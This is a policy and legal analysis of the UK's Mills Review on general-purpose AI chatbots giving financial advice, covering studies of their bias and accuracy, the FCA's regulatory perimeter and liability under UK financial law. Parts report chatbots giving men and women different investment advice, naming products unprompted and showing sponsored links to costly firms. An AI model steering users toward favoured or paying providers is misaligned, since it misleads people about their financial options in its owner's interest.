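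The wording of a request and the sex of the person asking also affect the advice. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked about 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for help with spending and investing, then sent the requests to GPT-5.2. It advised men to hold more in diversified share funds than it advised women to hold. To find out why, the researchers randomly added labels such as "I am a man" to requests that did not reveal the writer's sex. About two-thirds of the gap came from what men and women had written, and the remaining third from the label alone. In a simulation of people who followed the advice all their lives, those using requests written by men had about 5% more wealth at 60 than those using requests written by women. The researchers point out that human advisers also treat men and women differently.

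### Favouring particular products

Fewer than 3% of the people in that study mentioned a specific fund or share, yet GPT-5.2 often brought up products unprompted. Funds from the American manager Vanguard appeared in 7% of its answers, iShares funds in 3.4%, and cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin in 1.9%. Low-cost index funds are a conventional choice, so this may be sound advice, but a tool with millions of users can shift a lot of business by naming one provider more often than others. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that each model it tested in early 2025 tended to favour different products, especially when choosing stocks.

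These studies do not show that anyone paid for the mentions, since a model can favour a famous brand because the name appears often in its training text. The Which? tests found something closer to commercial steering. In 2025, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to tax-refund companies while discussing the free tool from HMRC, the tax authority. Laughlin describes these companies as notorious for high fees. In 2026, when the researchers asked how to sell a home quickly, Copilot displayed a sponsored link to a firm that buys houses for cash, often below market value.

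### Compared with an adviser, a website or nothing

Only 9% of consumers receive traditional regulated advice. For the rest, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is usually a website, a relative or no help at all, so a chatbot that makes mistakes could still leave them better off.

Choukhmane and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's advice with what their respondents were already doing. A third of the respondents held no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Following the advice once would have raised the proportion who own shares by 5 to 10 percentage points. In the lifetime simulation, almost everyone had built up more than $10,000 by age 30, mostly in cash, bonds and diversified funds. The results were similar with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

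The advice also had flaws. After someone lost a job, the recommended spending fell by roughly half, in line with income, even if they had savings to draw on. By economists' usual standards, many people would still have done better with the advice than they did without it. This assumes they followed it exactly, which real users may not do.

Direct comparisons with professional advisers are scarcer. According to Bakshi and colleagues, a 2026 study by Rumpf and co-workers found that one model's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as advice from lay and professional human advisers. The humans' lower sensitivity isn't necessarily a strength, since earlier research found that human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with very different circumstances.

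Regulated advisers also fall short of their standards. France's financial regulator, the AMF, sent mystery shoppers to bank branches between September 2025 and February 2026. According to its *Mystery shopping visits to bank branches*, the advisers asked inadequate questions about the customer, worse than in the two previous rounds, and mentioned fees too rarely. French bank staff are an imperfect guide to British independent advisers, but a more realistic benchmark for a chatbot than an adviser who never makes mistakes.

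In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues asked participants to choose a savings account for someone who could put away £200 a month for a year without withdrawing any of it. The right choice was a regular saver account. One group read a web page of questions and answers written by humans, another had both the page and a chatbot with AI-written text, and a third had only the chatbot. The chatbot-only group chose the right account less often than the other two. If a regular saver paid two percentage points more than an easy-access account, choosing the easy-access account would cost the saver about £26 in interest over the year.

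Unlike ChatGPT, however, the chatbot had a fixed script, and people could only click on three ready-made questions. Many hardly used it and so saw less information, but even heavy users did worse than people who read the web page. The experiment shows that accurate text can fail to help if people receive it in an awkward form, but it provides little evidence about tools that answer whatever people type.

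*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people act on AI investment recommendations. In a spring 2024 experiment, 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension among eleven products. Each then saw either an aggressive recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one from GPT-4o; both models are now obsolete. Afterwards, 81% of participants changed their portfolios, and about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final choices. The advice changed how much risk people took, but made no detectable difference to their expected return relative to that risk. Since everyone saw a recommendation, the experiment could not show how people would have fared without one.

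*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) included a group that received no advice. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to charity if they won. About 150 people discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, a similar number with another participant, and the rest with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much people chose to give. But the human advisers had no professional training, and deciding on a donation doesn't involve the technical difficulty of choosing a pension, so the result may not apply to financial products.

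### How often people lose money, and how much

The Review's evidence of actual harm comes from debt advisers and consumer groups, who described clients misled by AI. Mills adds that advisers then had the difficult job of steering these clients back to a safer course, and connects this to the "continued influence effect", in which false information keeps shaping decisions after someone corrects it. A client who has read that an old debt is unenforceable may keep ignoring the creditor's letters even after an adviser explains that the debt is enforceable.

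Mills reports the debt advisers' accounts without saying how many clients were affected or what they lost. Advisers also see only the people who come to them, so they miss those whose problem a chatbot solved and those who followed a bad answer but never sought help. Their accounts are compatible with the 2026 Which? test, in which tips for paying off debt were among the best-answered topics. General tips are easy to find online, but a client with rent arrears and a court date needs advice on their own case.

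The total harm is roughly the number of money questions people ask, multiplied by the share of answers that are seriously wrong, the share of those that people act on, and the average loss. Mills's figure of 9 million users is a starting point for the number of questions, but it doesn't show how often each person asks. The Which? marks cannot be converted into a rate of serious errors. The 37% in the pension experiment describes how far people followed two defensible portfolios, and people might treat a wrong answer about tax differently. Losses could range from £26 of interest to a refused medical claim or a lost home, and these tests don't show how common each one is.

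Asking users is not enough to establish how good chatbots' answers are, because users may not notice bad advice. In a laboratory study from April 2025, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, participants could not tell good advice from bad, and trusted the worse of two AI advisers more. In the FCA experiment, people who had been offered the chatbot were more likely to say they would use one in future, even though those who had only the chatbot chose worse accounts. Complaints are also a poor guide, because the Ombudsman generally cannot consider those about general-purpose chatbots.

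The tests show that general-purpose tools were still making mistakes with financial consequences in 2026. They do not establish how often users lose money, or whether the losses outweigh the benefits to people who would otherwise have had no help. None of the tests tracked how the answers affected British users' finances, or put the same questions to regulated British advisers. A study could do both by recruiting people with a financial decision to make, randomly assigning them to a current chatbot, a guidance website or an adviser, and checking their finances a year later.

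## The argument and recommendation of July 2026

When the Review came out, nobody had measured how much money people lose by following chatbots, and its case for an inquiry does not depend on such a figure. It depends mostly on who influences financial decisions and which rules bind them. Mills spreads the reasoning over several chapters, but it comes down to five premises:

1. People increasingly make decisions about money with the help of general-purpose AI tools, whose providers are outside the regulatory perimeter.
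2. As these tools move from explaining products to recommending and buying them, their work comes to resemble that of regulated firms.
3. Authorised firms have duties to their customers that the tools' providers do not have, so similar services compete under different rules.
4. Referral fees, paid placement and subscriptions could turn the tools into established advice-like businesses before regulators respond.
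5. Many users misjudge how much protection they have.

Mills concludes that the FCA should find out whether a perimeter based on activities still covers the companies that shape people's financial decisions. Plausible premises are enough to justify a few months of research, but regulating the tools would require much stronger ones.

### Who narrows the choice

British consumers already leave much of the choosing of insurance and mortgages to middlemen. Insurers sell only about 30% of home policies and 20% of motor policies directly, and around 90% of first-time buyers get their mortgage through a broker, according to FCA figures that Mills cites. Brokers, and comparison websites that arrange sales, generally need FCA authorisation. If people ask ChatGPT instead, a company outside the FCA's regulatory perimeter takes over the job of narrowing their options.

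The change could also make the narrowing harder to notice. A customer scrolling through a comparison website can see that a familiar insurer is missing, whereas a chatbot may name two providers without listing the ones it left out.

The evidence that influence has already shifted to AI platforms is weaker. Mills calls consumers' reliance on them for financial information "material and growing". The estimate of 9 million users supports "material", though some of them may use only their bank's own assistant. It can't show growth, because Yonder ran its survey only once. Reliance is probably growing, but the FCA would need to know how fast before deciding how urgently to act. Most people who consulted AI about a product also said they compared its answer with other information, so using AI does not always mean being influenced by it. Mills accepts that older routes will survive alongside AI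 in 2030, partly because many people want a person to guide them through something as complicated as a mortgage.

### From a question to a purchase

The second premise rests on a five-level scale of autonomy, for which Mills cites a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Each level is named after the role left to the human. Mills illustrates the scale with a consumer who first asks whether they are paying too much for insurance and later lets an AI agent switch the policy. An agent here is software that can take actions such as filling in a form or making a payment.

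Suppose a man's home insurance is about to renew at £340. At level 1 he is the operator. He pastes the renewal letter into a chatbot, asks what "escape of water" means, and does everything else himself. At level 2 he is a collaborator. He finds three quotes, and the chatbot compares them and revises the comparison when he mentions an expensive bicycle.

At level 3 the tool takes the lead and he becomes the consultant, the person it consults. It searches for policies, asks how much of any claim he could afford to pay himself, and recommends one at £270. He still decides whether to buy it. (The names are easy to mix up, and in one sentence of the executive summary the AI is the consultant.)

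At level 4, the homeowner is the approver. The agent completes the application and prepares to cancel the old policy, and he authorises both steps. At level 5, he is an observer. The agent switches insurers by itself each year, following instructions he gave months earlier to keep the house insured for its full rebuilding cost and never pay more than £300. He can read a log of what it did.

The risks change with each level. At level 1, a customer might get a wrong explanation of a term, which he could check against the policy. By level 5, it may be unclear whether he consented at all. If the cheapest policy under £300 excludes flooding, his instructions neither allowed nor forbade that, and he may not discover the exclusion until there is a flood. Mills doesn't expect every service to reach the top of the scale, and thinks full autonomy would fit poorly with both the current rules and British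 attitudes.

### Where the rules come under strain

Mills also rates how well five parts of the regulatory framework cope at each level, and the table summarises those ratings. Operational resilience means the rules on keeping important services running through a disruption.

| Part of the framework | Level 1: operator | Level 2: collaborator | Level 3: consultant | Level 4: approver | Level 5: observer |
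|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory perimeter | Works | More complex | Emerging pressure | Pressure | Possible mismatch |
| Advice/guidance boundary | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure | Possible arbitrage |
| Consumer Duty | Works | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure |
| Senior Managers Regime | Works | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure |
| Operational resilience | More complex | More complex | More complex | Pressure | Possible system-wide failure |

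The perimeter becomes harder to apply from level 3, where personalised recommendations begin to resemble regulated activity but may still fall outside it. Mills sees some difficulty even at level 2, because a tool can influence a choice by how it ranks and presents the options. At level 5, AI platforms could become the main way customers reach financial services, and the perimeter might not cover the companies with the most influence over them.

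The recommendations chapter opens with a more reassuring summary, in which the FCA's existing tools work well through level 3 and come under pressure at level 4. That fits the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which bind firms already inside the perimeter, but it contradicts the rating for the perimeter. Many people have already reached level 3, since most of those in the Yonder survey who used AI for financial tasks had it suggest what they should do. By Mills's own ratings, the perimeter was therefore under pressure in 2026, well before most people had an agent that could buy anything.

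These ratings are judgements, and Mills gives no test for telling "more complex" from "pressure". The scale also measures autonomy, which is different from the legal test. A tool with no autonomy can still make a recommendation, as it would if the man asked on the first day which of two policies to buy and got a one-word answer. An agent that pays the premium on a policy he chose himself acts more independently but recommends nothing. The scale is therefore more useful for working out what could go wrong than for deciding whether a service needs authorisation.

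### Who might be liable

Suppose the man buys the £270 policy on an AI tool's recommendation. His bicycle is then stolen from the shed, and he learns that the policy doesn't cover sheds. How he reached the insurer may affect whom he can hold responsible. Mills describes five models, which differ in who controls the app or assistant the customer deals with.

| Interface | Who guides the choice of provider | Competition concern | Who might be liable |
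|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant built into a phone's operating system | The operating-system company | It could act as a gatekeeper | Mainly the financial provider; the operating-system company might share liability |
| General-purpose AI app | The AI company | It could act as a gatekeeper | The financial provider; the AI company for its own role as go-between |
| Bank's app | The bank | It could keep customers within its own products | The bank |
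| Agent the customer chooses or builds | The agent | It may lack access to data and other firms' systems | The customer for the choice of provider; the provider for carrying out the product |
| Comparison service (aggregator) | The aggregator | It may lack access to data and other firms' systems | The aggregator for the choice of provider; the provider for carrying out the product |

Phone assistants could spread fastest, since Apple Pay and Google Pay showed how quickly people adopt a financial service that comes with the phone. General-purpose apps already have a large audience. Mills notes that Aviva and MoneySuperMarket have launched apps inside ChatGPT, and that in May 2026 OpenAI announced a way for users, initially in the United States, to connect their financial accounts. Banks have customers' trust and data but little reason to recommend a rival. An aggregator can search many providers,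 although an AI version may hide gaps in coverage that a visible list would reveal.

The customer's own agent could be the most loyal of the five, if it can search widely and has no sales target. Two American investment platforms, Robinhood and Public, already let customers connect their own agents to trade for them. But the customer also carries the most risk in this model. If the man's agent misread the policy, he would bear the consequences of the poor choice, and the insurer would be responsible only for the product it sold.

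He would be better placed with a bank's assistant, because he could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The AI app is the hardest case. Mills suggests that the AI company might be liable for its part in connecting him to the insurer, but he generally couldn't take the company to the Ombudsman while it remains outside the perimeter. He would have to establish its liability under ordinary contract or consumer law, perhaps in court, for a claim worth only the price of a bicycle. Mills labels all these allocations "possible" and cites no legal authority for them, so they are best read as a list of disputes still to be settled.

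### Different rules for similar help

Most of the regulated firms that responded to the Review complained that AI tools can offer tailored search, information and recommendations without following the rules that bind the firms. Mills takes the complaint seriously. An authorised firm has obligations covering its communications, advice, promotions and customer outcomes, while an AI company may have a similar influence without any of these obligations.

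Under targeted support, a bank can suggest a fund to the woman with £20,000 in savings because it suits a group of customers like her. To tailor the suggestion to her alone, the bank would have to give full regulated advice, which takes longer and costs more. But she can type her salary, her mortgage balance and her fear of losing money into Claude, and may get an answer that uses all three. Mills calls this regulatory arbitrage, which means providing much the same service where the rules don't apply.

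Mills also worries that an AI company could give away information and comparisons, build a huge audience, and then start earning commissions. If it eventually sought authorisation, it would enter the regulated market with customers and data gathered under lighter rules.

The firms making this complaint are potential competitors of the AI companies and have an interest in the outcome. Mills doesn't say how many of them raised it, or give an example of a firm that lost customers to a chatbot. Authorisation also has commercial value, since clear protection was the most common reason people gave for being willing to use AI with their money. Different rules are not always unfair. A newspaper columnist who praises index funds influences thousands of readers without assessing whether the funds suit each of them, and few people would call that unfair competition with financial advisers. The complaint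 is strongest when a chatbot, like an adviser, considers one person's circumstances and tells them what to buy.

Even then, unequal rules are a reason to re-examine the boundary, but they don't show which side should change. The FCA could seek to extend duties to AI companies or relax the limits on banks. Mills also raises the second option, suggesting that if AI becomes more capable and makes fewer errors, the FCA might adjust targeted support so that firms can use AI to give more individual help.

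### How the tools might make money

The fourth premise concerns how AI companies might earn money from financial decisions. Mills lists subscription tiers, referral arrangements, paid placement and "preferential routing", in which a tool sends customers to favoured providers.

Referral fees show the problem most clearly. The man's AI tool might find two suitable policies, one at £250 with no referral fee and one at £270 whose insurer pays the AI company £30. If the tool recommends the second, he saves £70 on his renewal quote and never learns that he could have saved £90. Across 100,000 such renewals, customers would overpay by £2 million, in amounts too small for most of them to notice or complain about. Mills warns that an interface can look like neutral help even though its owner designs it to increase sales.

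Mills puts subscriptions in the same list, although a company that earns its money from users has less need to favour an insurer. The worry with subscriptions is unequal access, because people who pay for better models may get better answers. In the survey, 11% of AI users paid for a tool outside work.

This premise is mostly a forecast. Mills describes the commercial side as "emerging" and offers little evidence that payments already distort financial recommendations. Which? later found a sponsored link in one of its 2026 tests, but one link doesn't establish that paid advice is an established business. Mills's concern about timing is better supported. After widening the definition of an investment for cryptoassets, the government took about two and a half years to name the activities it would regulate. If AI companies built a large referral business in that time, new rules would disrupt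 both the companies and the customers who had come to rely on them. But rules made too early might target a business model that never develops. Mills proposes that the FCA talk to the companies early and monitor how they make money, which seems proportionate to the evidence.

### What users think will happen if things go wrong

Most people in the survey were wrong or unsure about what protection they would have if a general-purpose AI tool gave them bad investment advice. People who had used AI for their finances were more likely to be wrong. Mills describes this as a possible gap between what consumers expect and what the rules provide. It is the best documented of the five premises.

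It is also the premise that could be addressed with the least regulation. A plain notice beside the answer, telling users that they cannot take a complaint to the Ombudsman, might correct the belief without changing the regulatory perimeter. It would not help someone who read the notice, followed the advice anyway and lost money. Whether that person should have a right to redress is a policy question that can't be settled by surveying what people currently believe.

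### What recommendation 1 asks the FCA to do

The short-term part of the recommendation is that the FCA should consider an inquiry into how widely people use general-purpose models that fall outside the perimeter, and with what effects. Mills wants the inquiry to examine:

- how consumers use AI, including general-purpose tools, to manage savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debts, and what this means for competition, innovation and growth;
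- the risks of harm to consumers, including how far their use has moved or will move along the autonomy spectrum;
- any effects on market integrity, and the potential for regulatory arbitrage;
- how the existing law and the FCA's Handbook apply, including the Perimeter Guidance Manual (PERG), and where there are gaps.

For the legal work, experts would examine how the advice/guidance boundary operates in a conversation, how the "by way of business" tests apply to a tool that was not built for finance, and how the rules on financial promotions and arranging deals apply when an AI takes a customer from first question to purchase without a break. The list of products omits insurance, even though Mills uses it to illustrate the autonomy spectrum. The omission may not be deliberate, but an inquiry that followed the list literally would not cover insurance renewals.

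The glossary comes close to assuming the answer to the legal questions. It defines "advice-like support" as highly personalised support from AI models that falls outside the perimeter, and adds that the same support would count as regulated advice if it fell inside. The lawyers are supposed to establish, among other things, whether such support does fall outside. If some of it is already regulated advice, the FCA would have an enforcement problem and might not need a new boundary.

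After gathering the evidence, the FCA would choose between three outcomes. It could amend its guidance, which it can do by itself. It could recommend changes to the perimeter, which the government would have to make. Or it could keep the current approach. The recommendation does not commit the FCA to seeking perimeter changes, and Mills notes that guidance could provide the early clarity companies need without new legislation.

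Read together, two passages in the report call for the review to be finished between 6 October 2026 and 6 January 2027. In the first, Mills writes that the FCA should consider "conducting" the review within three to six months of the report's date, which could mean only that it should begin by then. Two pages later, Mills recommends that it be "finalised" within the same period and that work start as soon as practicable. The FCA was free to set a different timetable or to decline to carry out the review.

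Mills also suggests a longer programme in which the FCA would keep monitoring how much people rely on AI, engage with the companies, work more closely with other regulators and prepare ways to intervene in stages. It would intervene if it found evidence of consumer harm, market distortion or arbitrage. Mills also recommends that the FCA consider asking the government for stronger powers under three existing regimes. This is slightly at odds with the inquiry, which might conclude that the current approach is adequate. If the FCA followed the advice in order, it would want the inquiry's findings before asking for the powers.

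The other six recommendations are to strengthen coordination and oversight across the financial system, monitor the move to autonomous AI and adapt the rules to it, expand the FCA's AI Lab, lay the foundations for AI agents in finance, build an AI-enabled model of supervision, and develop a free public-interest service that helps people manage their money.

### Which products Mills names

The formal wording of recommendation 1 names no product. The Review mentions ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together twice, both times as examples after the words "such as". On page 5, Mills gives the share of people who trust "tools such as" these three for financial advice, and on page 97 they appear in the explanation of why recommendation 1 matters. ChatGPT also appears without the other two on several pages, for example where Mills discusses the apps that financial firms have placed inside it. The Review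 also mentions Anthropic's Mythos model, but in connection with cybersecurity and firms' access to advanced models.

The three chatbots are therefore examples of a category that would also include Copilot, Perplexity and similar tools launched later. An inquiry confined to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would miss part of the market and soon be out of date.

### Reasons for restraint

Mills grants several points against extending the regulatory perimeter quickly, the most important being that the tools may help people who currently get no help. Few consumers receive traditional advice, and only 30% hold life insurance, income protection or a similar policy. About £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. If AI prompted people to move that money to accounts paying one percentage point more, savers would gain £3 billion a year before tax, although banks might then charge more for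 loans to recover the cost. Mills also suggests that general-purpose models could reach people whom neither traditional advice nor targeted support can serve.

Regulation could put some of this at risk, because a company that faced the full duties of an adviser might program its chatbot to refuse personal questions about money. That would protect users from the chatbot's mistakes, but they would also lose its explanations. The size of that loss depends on how good the answers are, so the inquiry would need evidence on benefits as well as harm.

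Mills also judges the framework sound and concludes that it should be adapted gradually rather than replaced. This counts against a separate rulebook for AI, but it has less bearing on where the regulatory perimeter should lie. The Consumer Duty may work very well for banks that use AI without protecting the customers of companies it doesn't cover.

Finally, the Review concedes that it found no sign of technology firms seeking to make financial services a core business. That weakens the competition argument, at least for now, because a company with no plans to sell mortgages is a less direct threat to a bank. It weakens the consumer argument less, because a chatbot can talk someone out of a pension even if its owner has no plans to enter the pensions industry. OpenAI's move to connect users' financial accounts also suggests how a general-purpose tool could become much more useful for finance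 without its owner becoming a bank.

### What the headlines made of it

The Next Web's headline, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*, went further than the Review. "Weigh" is defensible, since regulation is one possible result of the inquiry, but the Review gives less support for "directly" and "models". Mills recommends studying the tools' effect on consumers and then choosing between three outcomes. Even a change to the perimeter could apply to the company offering a consumer product rather than to the underlying model.

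The article is more careful than its headline and describes the remarks as "a signal rather than a policy". But The Next Web also reports that Mills suggested powers to make firms explain their models' decisions, to audit algorithms for fairness and to fine systems that harm consumers. The Review's seven recommendations don't include powers to demand explanations or audit for fairness, and they don't mention fines. The Review discusses explanations and audit trails mainly as things that authorised firms need for their own AI.

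The News International's *UK regulator may bring ChatGPT, Claude under its rules* (2026) and Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* also misstated the FCA's position. Both headlines presented it as considering regulation, when it had only received a recommendation to look into it. The law firm A&O Shearman told clients in the summary of *Report issued by the Mills Review* that the FCA "will" review the perimeter within three to six months, although the Review had only suggested this.

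Reuters worded the recommendation differently in two versions of its story. In *Financial services AI dangers highlighted by regulator's review*, Seers wrote that the regulator "has been urged to consider regulation" of large language models. An earlier version by Seers said Britain had been told to review whether the models should be regulated, which is closer to what Mills wrote. The fuller story, which Insurance Journal republished, added that the FCA was not bound to act and quoted Jonathan Herbst of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, who did not think Mills was proposing an immediate crackdown.

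Specialist readers mostly agreed. In *UK watchdogs should assess AI powers gap, financial regulator told in review*, Figueiredo (2026) reported that Mills stopped short of calling for wholesale new AI regulation. Freshfields' *The Mills Review* (2026) found no proposal for AI-specific rules.

The FCA's announcement was more cautious than the headlines. It listed the seven recommendations as matters for its Board and executives "to consider" and did not name any chatbot. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, thanked Mills for a "rich, comprehensive report" and said the regulator's existing approach, built on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, was critical to keeping pace with AI. His statement did not mention the perimeter or promise an inquiry.

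## Whether a chatbot's answer is already regulated advice

Mills wanted lawyers to examine how the existing rules apply to chatbots, but the FCA had already published an answer in its March 2026 report on the perimeter. It wrote that "consumers using general-purpose LLMs aren't receiving regulated advice" and have no protection from the Ombudsman or the compensation scheme. But a model that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter".

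The FCA's explanation is that general-purpose tools "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice, research, or decision making". This describes the tools' purpose but doesn't identify which part of the legal definition of advice is missing when one of them recommends a fund. The FCA listed the issue among those outside its perimeter, not among the changes it wanted, and said it would focus on helping consumers understand the boundary. The Treasury was vaguer when a peer asked about the risks of chatbot advice in November 2025. In *Financial Services*, the minister, Lord Livermore (2025), pointed to targeted support and data protection law without saying whether a chatbot's owner might need authorisation.

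On 11 August, the solicitor Gareth Fatchett (2026) challenged the FCA's position in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* Fatchett asked several widely available AI models for specific financial advice and wrote that the regulator's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", but accepted that there were legal complications. The FCA repeated its position later that month in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, which reported a survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. According to the FCA, 44% of them "mistakenly" believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, a belief that would be partly correct if Fatchett is right.

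### Two definitions of advice

An unauthorised company can give regulated advice without making a personal recommendation, though much of the debate, including the Review's contribution, is about whether chatbots make such recommendations.

The Treasury's list of regulated activities is in *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) Order 2001* (2001), and article 53 of that Order covers advising on investments. The FCA's *PERG 8.24 Advising on investments* breaks the definition into five elements:

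- the advice relates to an investment of a listed kind;
- it relates to a particular investment;
- the person receives it as an investor or potential investor;
- it is advice and not just information;
- it concerns the merits of buying, selling or otherwise dealing in the investment.

To make a personal recommendation under article 53, as reproduced in *Part II Specified Activities*, an adviser must also either present the investment as suitable for the person or base the recommendation on that person's circumstances. A recommendation issued exclusively to the public doesn't count. This narrower definition applies only to "appropriately authorised" firms, broadly those that already have permission for some regulated activity other than advising. For everyone else, only the five elements apply, and the FCA says it is "not relevant" whether the advice is a personal recommendation.

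The split dates from *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) (Amendment) (No. 2)* (2017), which narrowed the definition for authorised firms from 3 January 2018, according to the FCA's *Changes to the Regulated Activities Order*. As a result, an authorised bank needs no permission to advise when it tells the public that a named fund is good value, because the opinion isn't tailored to anyone, while an AI company without authorisation could be carrying on a regulated activity by giving the same opinion.

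The 2026 reforms left this arrangement in place. Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) (Providing Targeted Support) (Amendment)* explains that the order introducing targeted support made it a separate regulated activity, in a new article 55A, and that anyone providing it is not "advising on investments". An AI company would need permission to provide targeted support too. The FCA's *PERG 7.3 Does the activity require authorisation?*, updated on 27 March 2026, still limits advising on investments to personal recommendations only "for certain firms".

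### Opinions without a person behind them

The FCA writes in *PERG 8.28 Advice or information* that advice "requires an element of opinion on the part of the adviser", whereas information consists of facts or figures. A chatbot that states a fund's annual charge is giving information. If it adds that the charge is too high and that the user should switch to a named competitor, anyone would call that an opinion if a person had written it.

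OpenAI is unlikely to have a good defence in the fact that nobody there forms that opinion, reads the answer or knows that the user exists. In *PERG 8.30 Medium used to give advice or information*, the FCA says the medium "should make no difference" and lists an "interactive software system" among the ways to give advice. When software generates signals to buy, sell or hold particular investments, the FCA generally treats whoever is responsible for providing the software as the adviser.

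The FCA makes an exception if users control the settings and inputs so fully that the signals are really their own. An AI company could argue that this exception covers chatbots, since the user writes the prompt and supplies the figures. But someone who asks whether to sell a fund is asking the chatbot to decide how to weigh its charges against its past returns. The argument would be stronger if the user wrote out a complete trading rule and had the chatbot apply it.

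In 1998 the High Court held in *Re Market Wizard Systems (UK) Ltd*, under an earlier Act, that a company selling signal-generating software was giving investment advice. That supports Fatchett's side, although an AI company could point out that it sells a general tool and never wrote a rule about when to sell any particular investment.

Disclaimers probably matter less than users and companies might expect. If a chatbot writes "sell Fund A and buy Fund B" and then adds that it is not a financial adviser, it has still recommended a trade. The disclaimer might help an authorised firm show that it didn't present Fund B as suitable for the customer, but suitability is not part of the wider definition. A tool that explains what to compare without recommending a choice is much less likely to be giving regulated advice.

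### Particular products

Advice about a type of product falls outside article 53. The FCA's *Perimeter guidance on personal recommendations on retail investments* gives the lack of a specific product as an example of why advice might not be regulated. Advice to consider a global share fund is therefore generic, but advice to buy a named fund is not. The guidance also states that unauthorised firms cannot carry on any activity under article 53(1).

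Whether a chatbot has given regulated advice depends on its answer, which may be more specific than the question. In the study by Choukhmane and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.2 often named products without being asked to. A conversation can also become more specific. A chatbot might recommend share funds in its second reply, ask about the user's income in its fourth, and name a fund in its sixth. Insurance Journal reported Mills's view that continuous and adaptive recommendations may start to look like regulated advice. A court would have to decide whether to judge the sixth reply by itself or together with the earlier conversation, though under the wider definition, naming the fund could be enough to make the reply regulated advice.

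The investment must also be of a listed kind. Shares, funds and personal pensions qualify. General insurance also qualifies under the FCA's definition, and this includes the home insurance renewals that Mills uses as an example. Ordinary savings accounts do not qualify. Advising people which credit card to choose is not a general regulated activity either, although introducing them to a lender can be regulated. In the Yonder survey, a larger share of adults had used AI for savings accounts than for any other product, so much of what people ask would fall outside article 53 even if Fatchett's argument were accepted in full.

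### Whether AI companies are in the business of advising

The FCA's remark that chatbots "aren't set up" for financial advice makes most sense as a point about the business test. Article 53 does not require an adviser to intend to offer financial advice, but the person must carry on the activity by way of business. The Treasury has tightened that condition for advising on investments, where the person must carry on "the business of engaging in" such activities. The FCA takes this to mean that the regulated activities must amount to a business in their own right. It considers how regularly the person carries them on, whether there is a commercial element, how large they are, and how they compare with the rest of the business.

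An AI company can make a strong argument from the last of these factors. Its customers use the chatbot to write emails, fix computer code and plan holidays, and answering money questions is a small part of what it sells. In this respect it resembles the furniture maker that lent money to a struggling supplier.

But the furniture maker made only one loan, whereas the Yonder figures imply that roughly 5 million adults have AI suggest what to do about their finances. Some of them use their own bank's tools, and many suggestions concern budgeting or savings accounts, but an AI company could still be giving opinions on particular investments to far more people than any firm of advisers does. Probably the most important open question in the dispute is whether a court would compare that activity with the company's other work or with the work of other advisers. A company that launched a dedicated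 finance feature in the UK, such as the account linking OpenAI has introduced in the United States, would find it harder to argue that the activity is incidental.

A free chatbot service can still be commercial if it attracts subscribers or advertisers. Insurance is different, because a person advises on it by way of business only if they do it for remuneration. An AI company that earns nothing from an insurance answer therefore has a better defence than one that takes a £30 referral fee.

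### Overseas companies and publishers

Under the FCA's guidance, a company can carry on an activity in the UK over the internet without premises in the country, so it does not avoid the general prohibition just by answering British users from servers in America.

However, article 53 is subject to an exclusion for overseas persons. The exclusion covers advice from a company that does not carry on this type of activity from a permanent place of business in the UK, as long as the advice results from a "legitimate approach". An approach is legitimate if the customer makes it unprompted, or if the company prompted it without breaking the rules on financial promotions. Someone who opens ChatGPT and asks about a fund might well be making a legitimate approach.

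OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in London. An office that only does research or sells software to businesses might not count as a place from which the company advises on investments, but a court would need to know which company provides the service and what the office does. The exclusion could fully answer Fatchett's challenge on investments. If so, a British start-up offering the same chatbot from Manchester could need authorisation when its American competitor did not.

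AI companies might also turn to the exclusion for publishers, which lets a newspaper's money pages tip shares without a licence, although it looks like a poorer fit. Article 54 of *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) Order 2001* excludes written advice in a newspaper, magazine or other periodical, or in a service of "regularly updated news or information". The principal purpose of the publication or service, taken as a whole, must not be to give regulated advice or to lead people to buy investments.

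A general-purpose chatbot meets the purpose condition fairly easily. A private answer written for one user is harder to describe as part of a periodical or news service. Spoken answers are another problem because the exclusion covers advice "in writing or other legible form" and makes separate provision only for television and radio programmes.

The publishers' exclusion also does not cover "a personal recommendation falling within article 53(1A)". That would seem to rule out the exclusion for tailored chatbot answers, but article 53(1A) concerns appropriately authorised firms, so an AI company could argue that the restriction affects only them. For certainty, a chatbot's owner could ask the FCA for a certificate that its service qualifies for the exclusion, which would be conclusive unless the FCA revoked it.

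### Mortgages, pensions and debts

Other activities on the Treasury's list have their own tests. Article 53A, for example, covers advice to a borrower on the merits of entering into or varying a particular regulated mortgage. "Should I accept this lender's five-year deal?" is about a particular mortgage, while "Should I fix my rate or choose a tracker?" is generic. Unlike article 53, article 53A has no narrower version for authorised firms.

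Article 53E covers people with "safeguarded benefits", such as the guaranteed income from a final-salary pension. Advice on the merits of giving these up for a more flexible pension is regulated even if the adviser does not name the new scheme. So if someone asks a chatbot whether to turn an old final-salary pension into a pot of money, the answer could be the kind of advice that is regulated, even if it doesn't mention a product to buy.

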